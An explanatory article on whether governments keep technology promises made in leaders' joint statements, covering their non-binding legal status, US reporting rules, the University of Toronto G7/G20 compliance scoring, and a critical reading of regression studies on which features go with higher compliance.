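# What happens to technology commitments made in heads-of-state joint statements

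## What does a leaders' joint statement commit a government to?

A leaders' joint statement is a text that two or more heads of state or government agree on and publish jointly, usually at the end of a meeting. It is usually not legally binding. Presidents and prime ministers have used such statements to promise to limit hacking, cooperate on biotechnology, make clean energy cheaper and set safeguards on artificial intelligence. No court can enforce these promises, but governments have carried out some of them and quietly let others lapse.

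Researchers check individual commitments. A commitment is a single public promise about future action, precise enough that someone can establish whether the government kept it. Implementation means the government does what it promised.

### Treaties and everything else

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway explain in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that a state may owe reparations and face countermeasures if it breaks a treaty, but breaking a non-binding text has no consequence in international law. Governments care about this distinction. For the Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons, in force from 2003, George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding text, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed.

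Summit texts without legal force come in several forms. They differ mainly in whose agreement stands behind the words.

- A joint statement is one text that all the governments named in it have agreed. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set out their shared aims for the world after the war.
- A communiqué is a joint statement under a more formal name, often the long closing document of a conference, like the one the G8 leaders issued in June 2013. Some communiqués also hold one-sided passages. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 the United States and China agreed principles for their relations, and each added pledges of its own.
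- A chair's summary is the host's account of the meeting. Canada published one after the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis. The other members need not approve the wording, so it is weak evidence of what they promised.
- Paired fact sheets are separate but coordinated announcements of the same deal. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity in September 2015, which the White House announced in a fact sheet and China in its own account of Xi's visit. Bradley and colleagues leave this pair out of their count of joint statements. They suspect that a more formal agreement lies underneath, and as of 2023 neither government had disclosed it.
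- A readout is one government's own account, which the other side has not necessarily agreed. After Donald Trump met Xi in May 2026, the White House listed Chinese commitments on rare earths that the Chinese readouts left out, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

In American practice, whether a joint statement is legally binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. The US government treated a 2012 "joint statement" with Afghanistan as binding. It regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. The State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), distinguish binding agreements from documents with "political or moral weight", such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.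 They also treat vague wording as a sign that the parties did not intend to be bound.

A non-binding text can still be exact and demanding, while a treaty can require almost nothing. The depth of a commitment is how far it requires a government to depart from what it would have done anyway. Depth varies independently of legal force, so a reader has to check for each separately.

### What "politically binding" means

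Diplomats often describe a joint statement that is not legally binding as "politically binding". The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which University of Toronto researchers use to grade G7 and G20 promises, gives a working definition of the phrase. The researchers look for verbs that imply an obligation on the members' own behaviour. "Commit", "pledge", "promise" and "agree" count. "Welcome" and "urge" normally do not, and "support" and "promote" depend on context. A promise to continue an existing policy can also count, because it limits the members' room to change course later.

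That rule classifies sentences and can't show that any leader felt bound. The pressure to carry out a commitment comes from self-interest, reputation and the other side's ability to stop cooperating. Bradley and colleagues point out that the same forces account for much of the compliance with treaties too, since international law often has no enforcer. Officials still think of binding agreements as harder to abandon. One State Department lawyer told the researchers that the United States preferred binding form when "they wanted the country to pay attention to the agreement".

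### Who writes the text, and why it stays non-binding

Leaders rarely draft joint statements themselves. Each G7 and G20 leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, and the sherpas meet several times in the months before a summit. The host circulates a draft, and ministries propose paragraphs on their own subjects and strike out what they can't accept. Contested words stay in square brackets until someone concedes. Before a two-country meeting, the leaders' staff and the foreign ministries do much the same work on a smaller scale.

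Governments can also abandon a common text during preparations. Before the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, Canadian officials told reporters not to expect a final joint communiqué (Le Couteur, 2026, *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France*). Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026) reports that the summit ended without one, for the second year running, and that the G7 published nine documents on separate themes. Citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, Xinhua adds that the organisers had dropped the communiqué during preparations to avoid publicising the differences between the United States and its allies.

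Le Couteur describes the newer format as single-issue statements that "certain leaders" endorse. "We" in such a statement may therefore mean fewer than seven governments, and anyone tracing a promise needs to check the list of endorsers each time.

The most obvious reason joint statements lack legal force is timing. Leaders publish them during or at the end of a meeting, before any parliament has had a chance to ratify them, and most of the promises are too general to raise questions of enforcement. For more important deals, the main reason is domestic politics. When asked why the Iran deal was not a treaty, John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, told Congress that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that the agency prefers non-binding agreements because it wouldn't be obliged to continue if it lost its funding.

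The price is credibility. A text that is easy to sign is easy to leave, and the other side knows it.

### What American practice looks like in numbers

Bradley and colleagues built the first databases of such texts. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. Science, space and technology was the main subject of 13 percent of them. Defence was the most common main subject, at 28 percent.

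They found that 84 percent of the joint statements contain "will" and 12 percent contain "shall", although State Department lawyers advise negotiators to avoid both words in non-binding texts because either can suggest a legal duty. The lawyers recommend "should" or "intend to" instead. Leaders may feel free to use bold language because the format is informal. Readers can tell very little about a summit text's legal status from its strong verbs.

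The second database covers more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, such as memoranda of understanding between agencies, from 34 parts of the US government. These look much more like treaties, with numbered articles and exit clauses. About 47 percent refer to implementation, and a keyword search found mentions of inspections in 20 percent. Practical details missing from a joint statement may therefore appear later in an agency's memorandum, which the public may never see.

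The databases also suggest that non-binding agreements are overtaking binding ones, and interviews with officials in the United States and abroad support this. But older records are harder to find, and their absence would exaggerate the growth. Many other agreements are missing too. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 such non-binding agreements and had handed over only several hundred by the time of publication. The databases cover the agreements' wording and form but not what governments did afterward, so they can't show whether anyone kept the promises.

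### What the US government now has to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 made the State Department send Congress the binding agreements that presidents conclude without the Senate. It did not reach non-binding ones. Congress changed that in December 2022, with effect from 19 September 2023. The amended Act is in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, and it places these duties on the Secretary of State:

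- Every month, send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each binding agreement and each "qualifying non-binding instrument" from the month before, with the legal authority for it.
- For those that have taken effect, describe any new law or regulation that full implementation will require.
- Publish the non-binding texts, with the same information, at least every 120 days, subject to exceptions for classified and some military matters.

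An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests it in writing. Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies don't qualify. This could exclude many instruments on cyber and military technology, but an instrument's subject alone doesn't exclude it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI that the State Department did report.

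Leaders' joint statements mostly don't go to Congress, although the statute could be read to mean that they now routinely do. Under the implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department will "in most instances" not submit texts from the G20 and similar groupings if they become public within 30 days. The same goes for texts that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior US officials and their foreign counterparts.

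Bradley and colleagues would probably not object, since they think joint statements are already public and need no further regulation. Publication addresses secrecy, but a published communiqué does not come with a list of the laws and regulations that the promise would need, which the second duty above would have supplied. Congress can still make requests, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did in April 2025 in asking for the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deportees. The department handed over the diplomatic notes.

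Congress receives little explanation even for the instruments that are reported to it. The Government Accountability Office found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025, and that it was not collecting the legal authority for non-binding instruments from the agencies that made them. The Congressional Research Service found the result in the published reports, where the department gave the same general statement about the president's constitutional role in foreign affairs for every non-binding instrument through July 2026.

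### Three features of a promise

Since the law does so little to carry a joint statement forward, the wording has to do more. Three features recur in texts that look as if someone meant to act on them. This invented sentence has all three:

> We will set up *a joint group of officials from our health ministries* (working group) to draft common rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA *by 30 June 2028* (deadline). Each of us will *publish annually the share of orders that sellers screened, starting from a 2026 baseline* (verification hook).

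A working group is a named body of officials assigned to work on the commitment after the summit. A deadline is a date by which something must exist or happen. A verification hook is wording that lets someone check performance. Here it is a metric with a baseline and a duty to report, but a peer review or an inspection would also work. The Toronto researchers use the term compliance catalyst for any feature of wording or setting that may make a government more or less likely to act.

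None of the three gives a commitment depth. If sellers already screen nearly every order, the governments in the example could meet, publish their figures on time and change nothing. A working group is also easy to deliver, because two ministries can hold meetings for years without producing a rule.

### From the sentence to the budget

If a US president signed up to the sentence about DNA, the statement would have no standing in federal law and would give the health department no new power. An official would still have to be given the task. Bureaucracies tend, out of habit, to follow through on what they have said they will do. But if no ministry is named in the promise, no official is responsible for it, and each department can assume that it belongs to another.

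The department then needs legal authority. If an existing statute is broad enough, the president can use it, as Obama did when he waived sanctions to honour the Iran deal and issued emissions rules to support the US pledge under the Paris Agreement. Otherwise, Congress has to pass a new one, as it did with the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which put a non-binding scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds into American law. Requiring private DNA sellers to hand over screening data might well need a new law, and a joint statement cannot guarantee that Congress will pass it.

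In the United States, Congress controls funding, so a president can promise little more in a joint statement than to ask for it. In a joint statement of June 2000 on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium, the United States and Russia noted that Congress had appropriated $200 million and that the administration intended to seek more. Commitments between agencies can be more concrete. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration described to Bradley and colleagues how the agency might work with Canada on aircraft de-icing. An umbrella memorandum would have an annex setting up a research programme, and an appendix to that annex would commit each side to contribute $200,000.

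Officials write the rules or screen the orders only after that, and by then the leader who made the promise may have left office. In 1917 Robert Lansing, the US Secretary of State, reached an understanding with Japan over China. He later told the Senate that it stated American policy only for as long as the president and the State Department wished to continue it. Any successor can say the same of a joint statement, but not all do. William Howard Taft, as Secretary of War, described an agreement on jurisdiction at the two ends of the Panama Canal as revocable at will, but later administrations continued to observe it.

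## How can anyone tell whether a summit promise was kept?

The most systematic checks come from the G7 Research Group, a network of students, academics and professionals coordinated from the University of Toronto. It has published compliance reports on the G7 every year since 1996, and a sister group has covered the G20 since 2008. The analysts work from public documents and follow the Global Governance Program's coding manual, last revised in May 2026. They turn a long communiqué into a single percentage, which requires judgement at every step.

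### From a communiqué to a list of promises

Analysts first go through the leaders' documents and pick out the commitments. A passage has to meet five criteria:

- It is discrete, meaning that it names a separate action, a separate goal or both.
- It is precise enough to measure. "Growth" passes because economists measure it, but "peace" or "prosperity" alone usually fails.
- It binds the members politically, which analysts judge mainly from the verb.
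- It concerns the future, so praise for past action doesn't count.
- It binds the members themselves or a body they control. "NATO should" counts in a G7 text because G7 members dominate NATO. It would not count in a text from the BRICS group of emerging economies.

The verbs that mark a commitment include "will", "must", "seek", "intend to" and usually "should", so the list includes the soft wording that State Department lawyers recommend. Analysts also have to read "support" closely, because supporting an institution's work counts as a commitment but supporting its role or principles does not.

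One sentence can contain several commitments. A pledge to cut dependence on imported energy through conservation and through alternative sources counts as two, because it names two measurable actions. A pledge with a list after "including" often counts as one. In the G7 leaders' 2025 AI statement from Kananaskis, the line "We will power AI now and into the future" has the right verb for a commitment, but a coder could fairly call it too vague to count. A later sentence, on working with developing countries to close digital divides, is on the list of commitments.

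These choices affect the totals a little. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the official tally for Kananaskis as 148 commitments. A magazine article by the same two researchers in *G7 France* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) gives 150.

### Which promises get checked

The Research Group doesn't have enough people to check everything, so it picks "priority commitments" to assess. It assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis. The year before, it assessed 20 of the 469 from the Apulia summit in Italy, or about 4 percent.

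The group's leaders and partner institutions rank the commitments by importance and try to cover the whole agenda, with at least two from each of the summit's priority themes and at least one from each document that contains any. After that, they may favour promises that governments can fulfil within a year and that analysts can easily find information about. This is sensible for a project run by volunteers, but it tilts the sample towards quick, well-documented promises. Because the selection isn't random, the scores describe only the chosen 20, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for applying them to the rest.

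### How a government earns its score

Each member gets one of three scores on each commitment:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for failure, or for action against the commitment

Analysts look for several kinds of action. The weakest is an official publicly repeating the promise. Stronger ones are a formal review, new money, and new programmes or laws. Analysts weigh all the evidence together, and one action is rarely enough to earn a score.

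A government gets 0 if it has launched a programme but not finished it, and can also get 0 if its parliament or constitution stood in the way. If analysts exhaust their sources and find nothing, they give −1. That rule would be harsh on a government that kept its promise in secret, for example by quietly calling off its hackers, because a student analyst in Toronto might find no evidence of it.

To get a percentage, the researchers average the scores, add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, so an average of +0.50 becomes 75 percent.

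Analysts count what governments do between one summit and the next, usually about a year, but stop a few weeks early so that they can publish in time. They have to divide longer targets into annual ones, and the manual contains two ways to do it. In one passage, a promise to raise $100 billion over five years requires $20 billion in the first. In another, analysts should expect multi-year funding to grow by a steady percentage rather than in a straight line. If a government promised to double aid in six years, the first method would require a rise of about 17 percent in the first year, and the second about 12 percent. A rise of 14 percent would therefore meet the first-year target only under the second method.

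Analysts can give a government credit for fulfilling a promise even if it did so by chance, though evidence that the summit led to the action strengthens the case for a good score. Action before the summit generally doesn't count. The main exception is a government that had already done everything the promise requires. If the leaders promise to ratify a treaty, a member that ratified it years ago gets +1 for not withdrawing.

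### Scoring one AI promise

At Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in working life. This could be read in many ways, so the analysts had to write their own test, which Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) set out in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. A member needed at least four "strong actions" to score +1. It scored 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones, such as attending meetings or voicing support. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusiveness would score −1.

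Seven of the eight members, counting the European Union, got +1, and France got 0. The analyst who assessed France found many supportive speeches but only "a few strong actions", and noted the lack of significant spending or legal reform.

A second coder could reach +1 for France from the same evidence. The examples of strong actions include retraining programmes, support for AI jobs, work with universities and leading global summits on AI and work, and the test does not require large sums or new laws. France had done something in all four areas. It had announced AI training for finance ministry staff and put €400,000 into a workshop expected to create about 30 AI jobs. A national research institute had signed a partnership with a university to develop AI skills, and France had hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, which had a side theme on the future of work.

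A stricter coder might give Germany a 0. Germany's analyst counted the EU's AI Act, which also applies in France but doesn't appear in the French entry. The analyst also counted an €8.3 million centre to help medium-sized companies adopt AI, a UN resolution on privacy and a conference on AI and the labour market. Most of these actions have little to do with equal opportunities at work, and a coder who insisted on that part of the promise might find only one or two strong actions.

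Careful coders could make either choice. Raising France to +1 would lift the average for this promise from 94 to 100 percent, while lowering Germany instead would cut it to 88. The summit's overall result would barely change, because one step on one of 160 scores moves it by about 0.3 points. Random disagreements mostly cancel out across that many scores, but a shared habit of leniency would raise the overall result.

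### The latest results

The newest overall result is the final score for Kananaskis, published in June 2026. It covers action up to 1 June.

| Summit | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall 2021 | 85% | 90% |
| Elmau 2022 | 85% | 90% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 90% | 96% |
| Apulia 2024 | 88% | 92% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 75% | 80% |

Kananaskis has the lowest score of the five, although it is still slightly above the G7's long-run average, which *G7 France* gives as 78 percent. The European Union came first with 95 percent and Japan last with 65. Scores can also fall during the year. The United States' score on peace in the Middle East dropped from +1 to −1 between the interim and final reports.

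The Global Governance Program scored G20 members' compliance with 11 priority decisions from their emergency summit on Covid-19 in March 2020. Over about two months, members averaged 72 percent, ranging from 95 percent for Germany to 50 percent for Mexico.

The interim score of 75 percent is not the share of promises kept, because partial compliance counts as 50 percent. An average of 75 can come from half the scores being full and half partial, or from three quarters being full and one quarter complete failures. A summit where every member started on every promise but finished none would score 50.

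*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists 160 country scores, of which 92 were full, 56 partial and 12 failures, so members had fully complied in 57.5 percent of cases. Only one of the 20 promises, on investment in quantum technology, had full compliance from every member. By the final report, 106 scores were full, 45 partial and nine failures, and four promises had full compliance from every member. The final results can therefore be accurately reported as 80 percent (the average score), 66 percent (the share of full scores) or 20 percent (the share of promises that every member fully kept).

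### What governments report about themselves

The G7 governments also publish accounts of their own performance. The first full one, the G8's *Muskoka Accountability Report* (2010), covered development promises and reported that donors were falling short of the aid increase they had announced at Gleneagles in 2005. Official reports can therefore be unflattering, and those that track money can be more exact than a three-point scale.

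Others are closer to a list of activities. In *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, Canada's industry department, ISED, has published the members' accounts of how they are carrying out the AI plan from Kananaskis. Japan's entry includes a budget of ¥196.9 billion and its AI Act. But Japan enacted that law in May 2025, a month before the summit, so the summit can't have caused it. The Toronto analysts gave Japan a 0 on a narrower promise from the same summit, to sustain investment in AI programmes for small and medium-sized firms.

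Official and independent reporting sometimes overlap. The G7 Research Group (2025) also wrote a government-funded review of G7 action on energy and climate for Canada's environment department, "highlighting concrete progress and notable contributions". The group's compliance reports receive no direct financial support. They are a better starting point for a reader looking for failures, though government funding doesn't make the review wrong.

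### Do high scores only mean easy promises?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this suspicion about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments choose what they sign, and that if governments mostly agree to what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high and there will be nothing to enforce. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little, because states comply with most treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them.

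The argument rests on game theory. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs. The deeper the cuts, the more each side can gain by cheating while the other complies, so a deeper deal needs a larger threatened penalty to deter cheating. Governments that can't agree on the penalty settle for a shallower deal and keep it. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep a demanding agreement without enforcement.

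The main target was the "managerial" school of Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, set out in *On Compliance* (1993). They thought governments seldom break treaties deliberately, and more often fail to comply because the wording is unclear, they lack money or staff, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. They recommended reporting, technical help and discussion, and gave sanctions only a small role.

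Governments sign agreements that suit them, which has led to the charge that these agreements are shallow. One reply is that negotiating can change a government's view of what suits it, and officials tend to follow the agreed rule by default afterwards, so even a promise close to a government's interests can change what it does.

The disagreement is about promises that are hard for governments to keep. Settling it would require separate compliance rates for deep and shallow promises, which the Toronto data only partly provide. John Kirton, who directs the Research Group, sorted the 20 Kananaskis promises by whether their wording commits members to do more than before. In the Global Governance Program's manual, he reports interim compliance of 78 percent for the 12 ambitious promises and 35 percent for the other eight. The harder promises seem to do better, which would be a problem for Downs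 and colleagues' argument.

Most of that gap exists because Kirton halved the scores of the unambitious promises, as a penalty, before comparing them. Since the overall average was 75 percent, their original score must have been about 70 percent. The remaining eight-point difference is small for 20 promises.

The sorting also depends on verbs, which are a poor guide to depth. "Promote" counts as ambitious, so the promise to promote investment in quantum technology does too. Every member had fully complied with it within about six months, which is not surprising because most of them already had national quantum programmes. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to produce something new, a roadmap for a critical minerals market based on common standards. That fits the depth argument, though it is only one case.

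The managerial school can cite the rise in full scores from 92 in December 2025 to 106 in June 2026, so some of the earlier shortfall was probably just lateness. But analysts also had five more months to find evidence, which would raise scores even if governments had done nothing new.

Summit promises probably suffer more from the depth problem than treaties do. Breaking them carries no penalty, and any government can remove a demanding commitment during drafting.

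### Implementation and effect

A promise's effect is the difference that the promise itself made. A promise can score well on implementation and badly on effect, or the other way round.

Here is an invented example with two promises to cut emissions. In both cases the government would have cut them by 9 percent anyway.

| | Promised cut | Actual cut | Implementation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
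| Shallow promise | 10% | 10% | Full | 1 point |
| Deep promise | 30% | 20% | Partial | 11 points |

The deep promise scores worse but does far more good. A promise's depth is the promised cut minus the 9 percent cut that would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Its effect is the actual cut minus the same 9 percent, assuming nothing else changed.

The Toronto scores measure government action, which the manual calls first-order compliance. They don't measure whether the action produces the results that leaders wanted. At Apulia, the leaders reiterated their commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, and Rudolph and MacKellar report that all eight members scored +1. Israel and Hamas were still at war when the assessment period ended in May 2025.

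The manual also has a rough formula for potential impact, which multiplies each member's compliance by the size of its economy. On the Covid-19 promises, the United States scored only 59 percent for compliance and Germany scored 95 percent, but the formula still puts the United States well ahead. This is a sensible way to weight countries, but it can't show whether the promises changed what any of them did.

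To estimate a promise's effect, researchers need to work out what would have happened without it. They would start with a baseline from before the summit and look for similar governments that didn't make the promise. Suppose several countries agree to screen orders of synthetic DNA, and the share of orders their sellers screen rises from 70 to 85 percent in two years. If the share rises from 70 to 82 percent over the same period in comparable countries outside the deal, the promise may account for three of the 15 percentage points.

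Even that three-point estimate could be wrong. The countries that signed may already have been planning new rules, which would make it too high, or sellers may have applied the stricter rules to customers everywhere, which would make it too low.

A G7 promise may have no good comparison group. Researchers then have to trace the decision through draft laws, budget requests and interviews with officials, and check whether the plans existed before the summit. They also need to rule out other sources of pressure, since the same promise often appears in statements from other international meetings or in a government's own programme.

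## Which features go with higher compliance at the G7 and G20?

The Toronto researchers and their partners have scored enough promises to look for patterns in which ones governments keep. Rapson and Kirton's *AI for Global Governance* (2024) is the largest such attempt, using 5,994 scores from the G7 and 7,940 from the G20 on promises made up to 2021. Members had fully complied in 62 percent of the G7 cases and 54 percent of the G20 cases. Partial compliance doesn't count towards these rates.

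Rapson and Kirton ran a binomial regression, which estimates how much one feature changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the other features stay the same. The features included the promise's wording and subject, ministers' meetings, the host country and the state of the economy. The last column of this table applies each reported change to the group's average rate.

| Group | Feature | Reported change | Chance of full compliance |
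|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (average 62%) | Promise mentions democracy or human rights | +105% | 77% |
| G7 | Ministers met before the summit | +30% | 68% |
| G7 | G7 formed an official body on the same subject | +22% | 67% |
| G7 | Country hosted the summit | +19% | 66% |
| G20 (average 54%) | Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| G20 | Ministers met after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| G20 | Country hosted the summit | +46% | 63% |
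| G20 | Promise uses more binding language | +37% | 62% |
| G20 | Promise has a multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
| G20 | Promise states a date | −40% | 41% |
| G20 | Promise states a sum of money | −55% | 35% |

### From odds to chances

Rapson and Kirton describe these figures as effects on the probability of compliance, but they must be changes in odds, which this type of regression normally produces. In the same G7 analysis, the figure for social policy promises is +166 percent, and raising a 62 percent probability by that much would give an impossible 165 percent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they have no upper limit.

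A 62 percent chance means odds of 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. A new official body is associated with odds 22 percent higher, or 1.99. Dividing 1.99 by one plus itself, or 2.99, converts the odds back to a chance of 67 percent. The official body is therefore associated with a gain of about five percentage points. A 22 percent increase in the probability itself would be a gain of almost 14 points.

The average G20 compliance rate of 54 percent means odds of 0.54 / 0.46, or 1.17. For a promise with a date, the odds are 40 percent lower, or 0.70, which gives a compliance rate of 0.70 / 1.70, or 41 percent. That is a large drop, but smaller than the fall to 32 percent that "40 percent less likely" would suggest. All these conversions are rough, because the average rates already include promises that have the feature.

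The largest figure in the table, for promises that mention democracy or human rights, is a good reason not to treat any of the figures as causal effects. Adding the words "human rights" to a plan for undersea cables would be unlikely to double the odds of compliance. Promises with such language probably differ from others in ways the model doesn't capture.

The results for subjects also differ between the G7 and G20. Promises on international cooperation have 138 percent higher odds of full compliance in the G7 and 40 percent lower odds in the G20. Promises on digital technology have 130 percent higher odds in the G7 and 19 percent higher odds in the G20, which would mean a 79 percent chance of full compliance in the G7 and 58 percent in the G20.

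### How little the features explain

All the variables together explain only 7.3 percent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3 percent in G20 compliance. Rapson and Kirton use McFadden's pseudo R², which compares the model's fit with the fit of a model that gives every case the same average chance:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the full model / log-likelihood of the average-only model)

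A pseudo R² of 0 means that the features add nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. Pseudo R² tends to be lower than ordinary R², so 7 or 8 percent is not quite as poor as it seems, but it is still low. A forecaster who knew only the G7 average would have given what a government actually did a probability of 51 percent on average (using the geometric mean). With the full model, that rises to about 54 percent.

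Rapson and Kirton accept that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or be purely random. Their earlier G20 analysis, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (2020), also explained about 7 percent of the variation in compliance. They suggested that compliance may depend mostly on things outside the G20's control.

The number of scores also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The G20 has about 20 members, so its 7,940 scores come from only about 400 promises. A promise's deadline is the same for every member, so a test of deadlines has closer to 400 independent cases than 8,000. Rapson and Kirton don't mention correcting for this, and without a correction the regression would overstate the certainty of its findings about wording.

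### Can a model predict which promises will fail?

Rapson and Kirton argue that the data can still be useful for prediction. They built models on some of the scores and tested them on others they had held back. A regression got 67 percent right. A random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on the answer, got 88 percent right for the G7 and 86 percent for the G20. They turned this work into a free online tool so summit organisers could find the weakest promises while the leaders were still meeting.

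Always guessing "kept" would be right about 62 percent of the time for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20. The regression's 67 percent accuracy is five points better if that figure is for the G7, or 13 points better if it is for the G20. The random forest beats always guessing "kept" by 26 points for the G7 and 32 for the G20, a surprisingly large gain from variables that explain so little in the regression.

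Some of the gain may come from the forest's ability to pick up combinations of features that a simple regression misses. The rest may come from how Rapson and Kirton split the data for training and testing, which they don't describe. Members tend to score similarly on the same promise, because an easy promise is easy for nearly everyone. If individual scores were held back at random, the forest had usually already trained on other members' scores for the same promise. It could use the summit, subject and wording to link a held-back score to those scores.

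In the extreme case where every member keeps the same half of the promises and nobody keeps the rest, a model that had only memorised which promises were kept would get almost every held-back score right, but would do no better than a coin toss at the next summit. A fair test would hold back whole summits, ideally the most recent, and predict their scores from earlier summits.

The published forecasts for the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi seem to depend mainly on a promise's subject. Eight of the 20 promises with the lowest predicted compliance were about trade. All eight had the same predicted chance of compliance, 30 to 40 percent, and the same three members most at risk of not complying (Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey). Yet one was a pledge to support policies that enable trade, and another was a pledge to discourage protectionism, which is much harder.

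### Official bodies and ministers' meetings

Of the features in these statistics, an official body is the closest to a working group. Rapson and Kirton's +22 percent applies when the G7 formed a body of officials on the same subject as the promise, whether or not the promise mentions it. Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts*, tested the wording of promises and found no significant effect when a promise named a body that the leaders had created.

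Warren (2021) reports a more favourable result in *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change*. G7 climate promises were 33 percent more likely to have higher compliance in the year the G7 formed an official body on the subject, and 20 percent more likely the year after. Warren cites *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson 2021) for these figures. But the 1 April version of that paper lists the effect of official bodies as a question for further research, so the figures are hard to check.

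More analyses cover ministers' meetings, and most find higher compliance when ministers have met on the same subject. Kirton and Rapson put the difference at 4.4 percent in the G20. Warren found that G7 climate compliance averaged 77 percent in years when environment ministers met and 69 percent in years when they didn't. But Cormier found essentially no effect across 2,764 G8 scores in *Models of Compliance* (2018). When Cormier split the scores by subject in *Compliance by Policy Area* (2018), development meetings went with higher scores only where there was also an accountability mechanism.

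A ministerial meeting before a summit could help by getting ministries to agree on the details. But in the G20, a ministerial meeting after the summit goes with nearly as large an increase in the odds of compliance. A later meeting can't have improved the text, though it might push officials to follow through. Or perhaps ministers meet mostly on subjects where their governments already have staff, money and plans, and would have done much of the work anyway.

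### Strong verbs

Among features of wording, binding language is the most consistently associated with higher compliance. Kirton and Rapson classified words such as "promise" and "pledge" as highly binding, and "support" and "should" as weakly binding. G20 promises with highly binding wording had about 12 percent higher compliance, after controlling for the size of the economy, the year and other features of the promise.

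Kirton and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for climate. In the G20, compliance averaged 77 percent for strongly worded promises and 67 percent for weakly worded ones. (Their introduction reverses this, but the results and the appendix both support it.) Only seven of the promises were strongly worded. If every member had failed on one of those seven instead of fully complying, the average would have dropped by 14 points, more than the whole gap. For G7 climate promises, the gap was only three points, 75 percent against 72.

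In an older example from the Global Governance Program's manual, Kirton sorted 21 promises from the G7's 1996 summit in Lyon by how binding their verbs were. The 12 with strong verbs averaged 78 percent compliance, and the nine with weak verbs averaged 60 percent. Unlike in his comparison for Kananaskis, he doesn't appear to have halved the weaker group's scores first.

Kirton and Rapson suggest that strong language creates a shared sense of urgency, and they recommend it for high-priority promises. They also warn that it may not cause the higher compliance. The link could easily run the other way, with leaders accepting "pledge" when they already intend to act and asking for "support" when they don't. If so, changing the verb would not improve compliance unless leaders' plans also changed.

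### Why deadlines look bad in some analyses and good in others

Deadlines go with lower compliance in the G20 regressions. Besides the lower odds in the table, Kirton and Rapson found that commitments with a specific date had about 15 percent lower compliance. Bracht and Nguyen (2018), in *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, also got a negative estimate for multi-year timetables.

Deadlines appear to have a better record in the work on climate. Warren found that compliance with G7 climate promises averaged 74 percent for those with a one-year timetable, 72 percent for those with a multi-year one and 73 percent overall. Natasha Pirzada, in *G7 performance on climate change*, from *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026), gives 76 percent for those with a one-year or multi-year deadline, against 74 percent for all climate promises, and recommends specific deadlines on this basis.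 Kirton and colleagues report that G20 climate compliance rose with deadlines of six months or less, but give no figure.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the clearly bad results all come from the G20. Rapson and Kirton don't include deadlines among their main G7 results, and Bracht and Nguyen's G7 estimate for multi-year timetables is slightly positive. The G7 climate figures are all within two points of the average, which is too close to mean much. Pirzada's 74 percent is based on 103 promises. If 30 of them had deadlines, raising two of those from 50 to 80 percent would produce the whole gap.

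Pirzada's 76 percent for climate promises with a deadline is above the average for climate but below the G7's 78 percent for all subjects. The right comparison would be with similar climate promises that have no deadline.

Regressions are meant to make that kind of comparison, while the climate averages have no controls. Warren reports that G7 climate compliance rose from 54 percent in the 1980s to 80 percent from 2015 on. If deadlines became more common over the same years, commitments with deadlines would have higher average compliance even if the deadlines had no effect.

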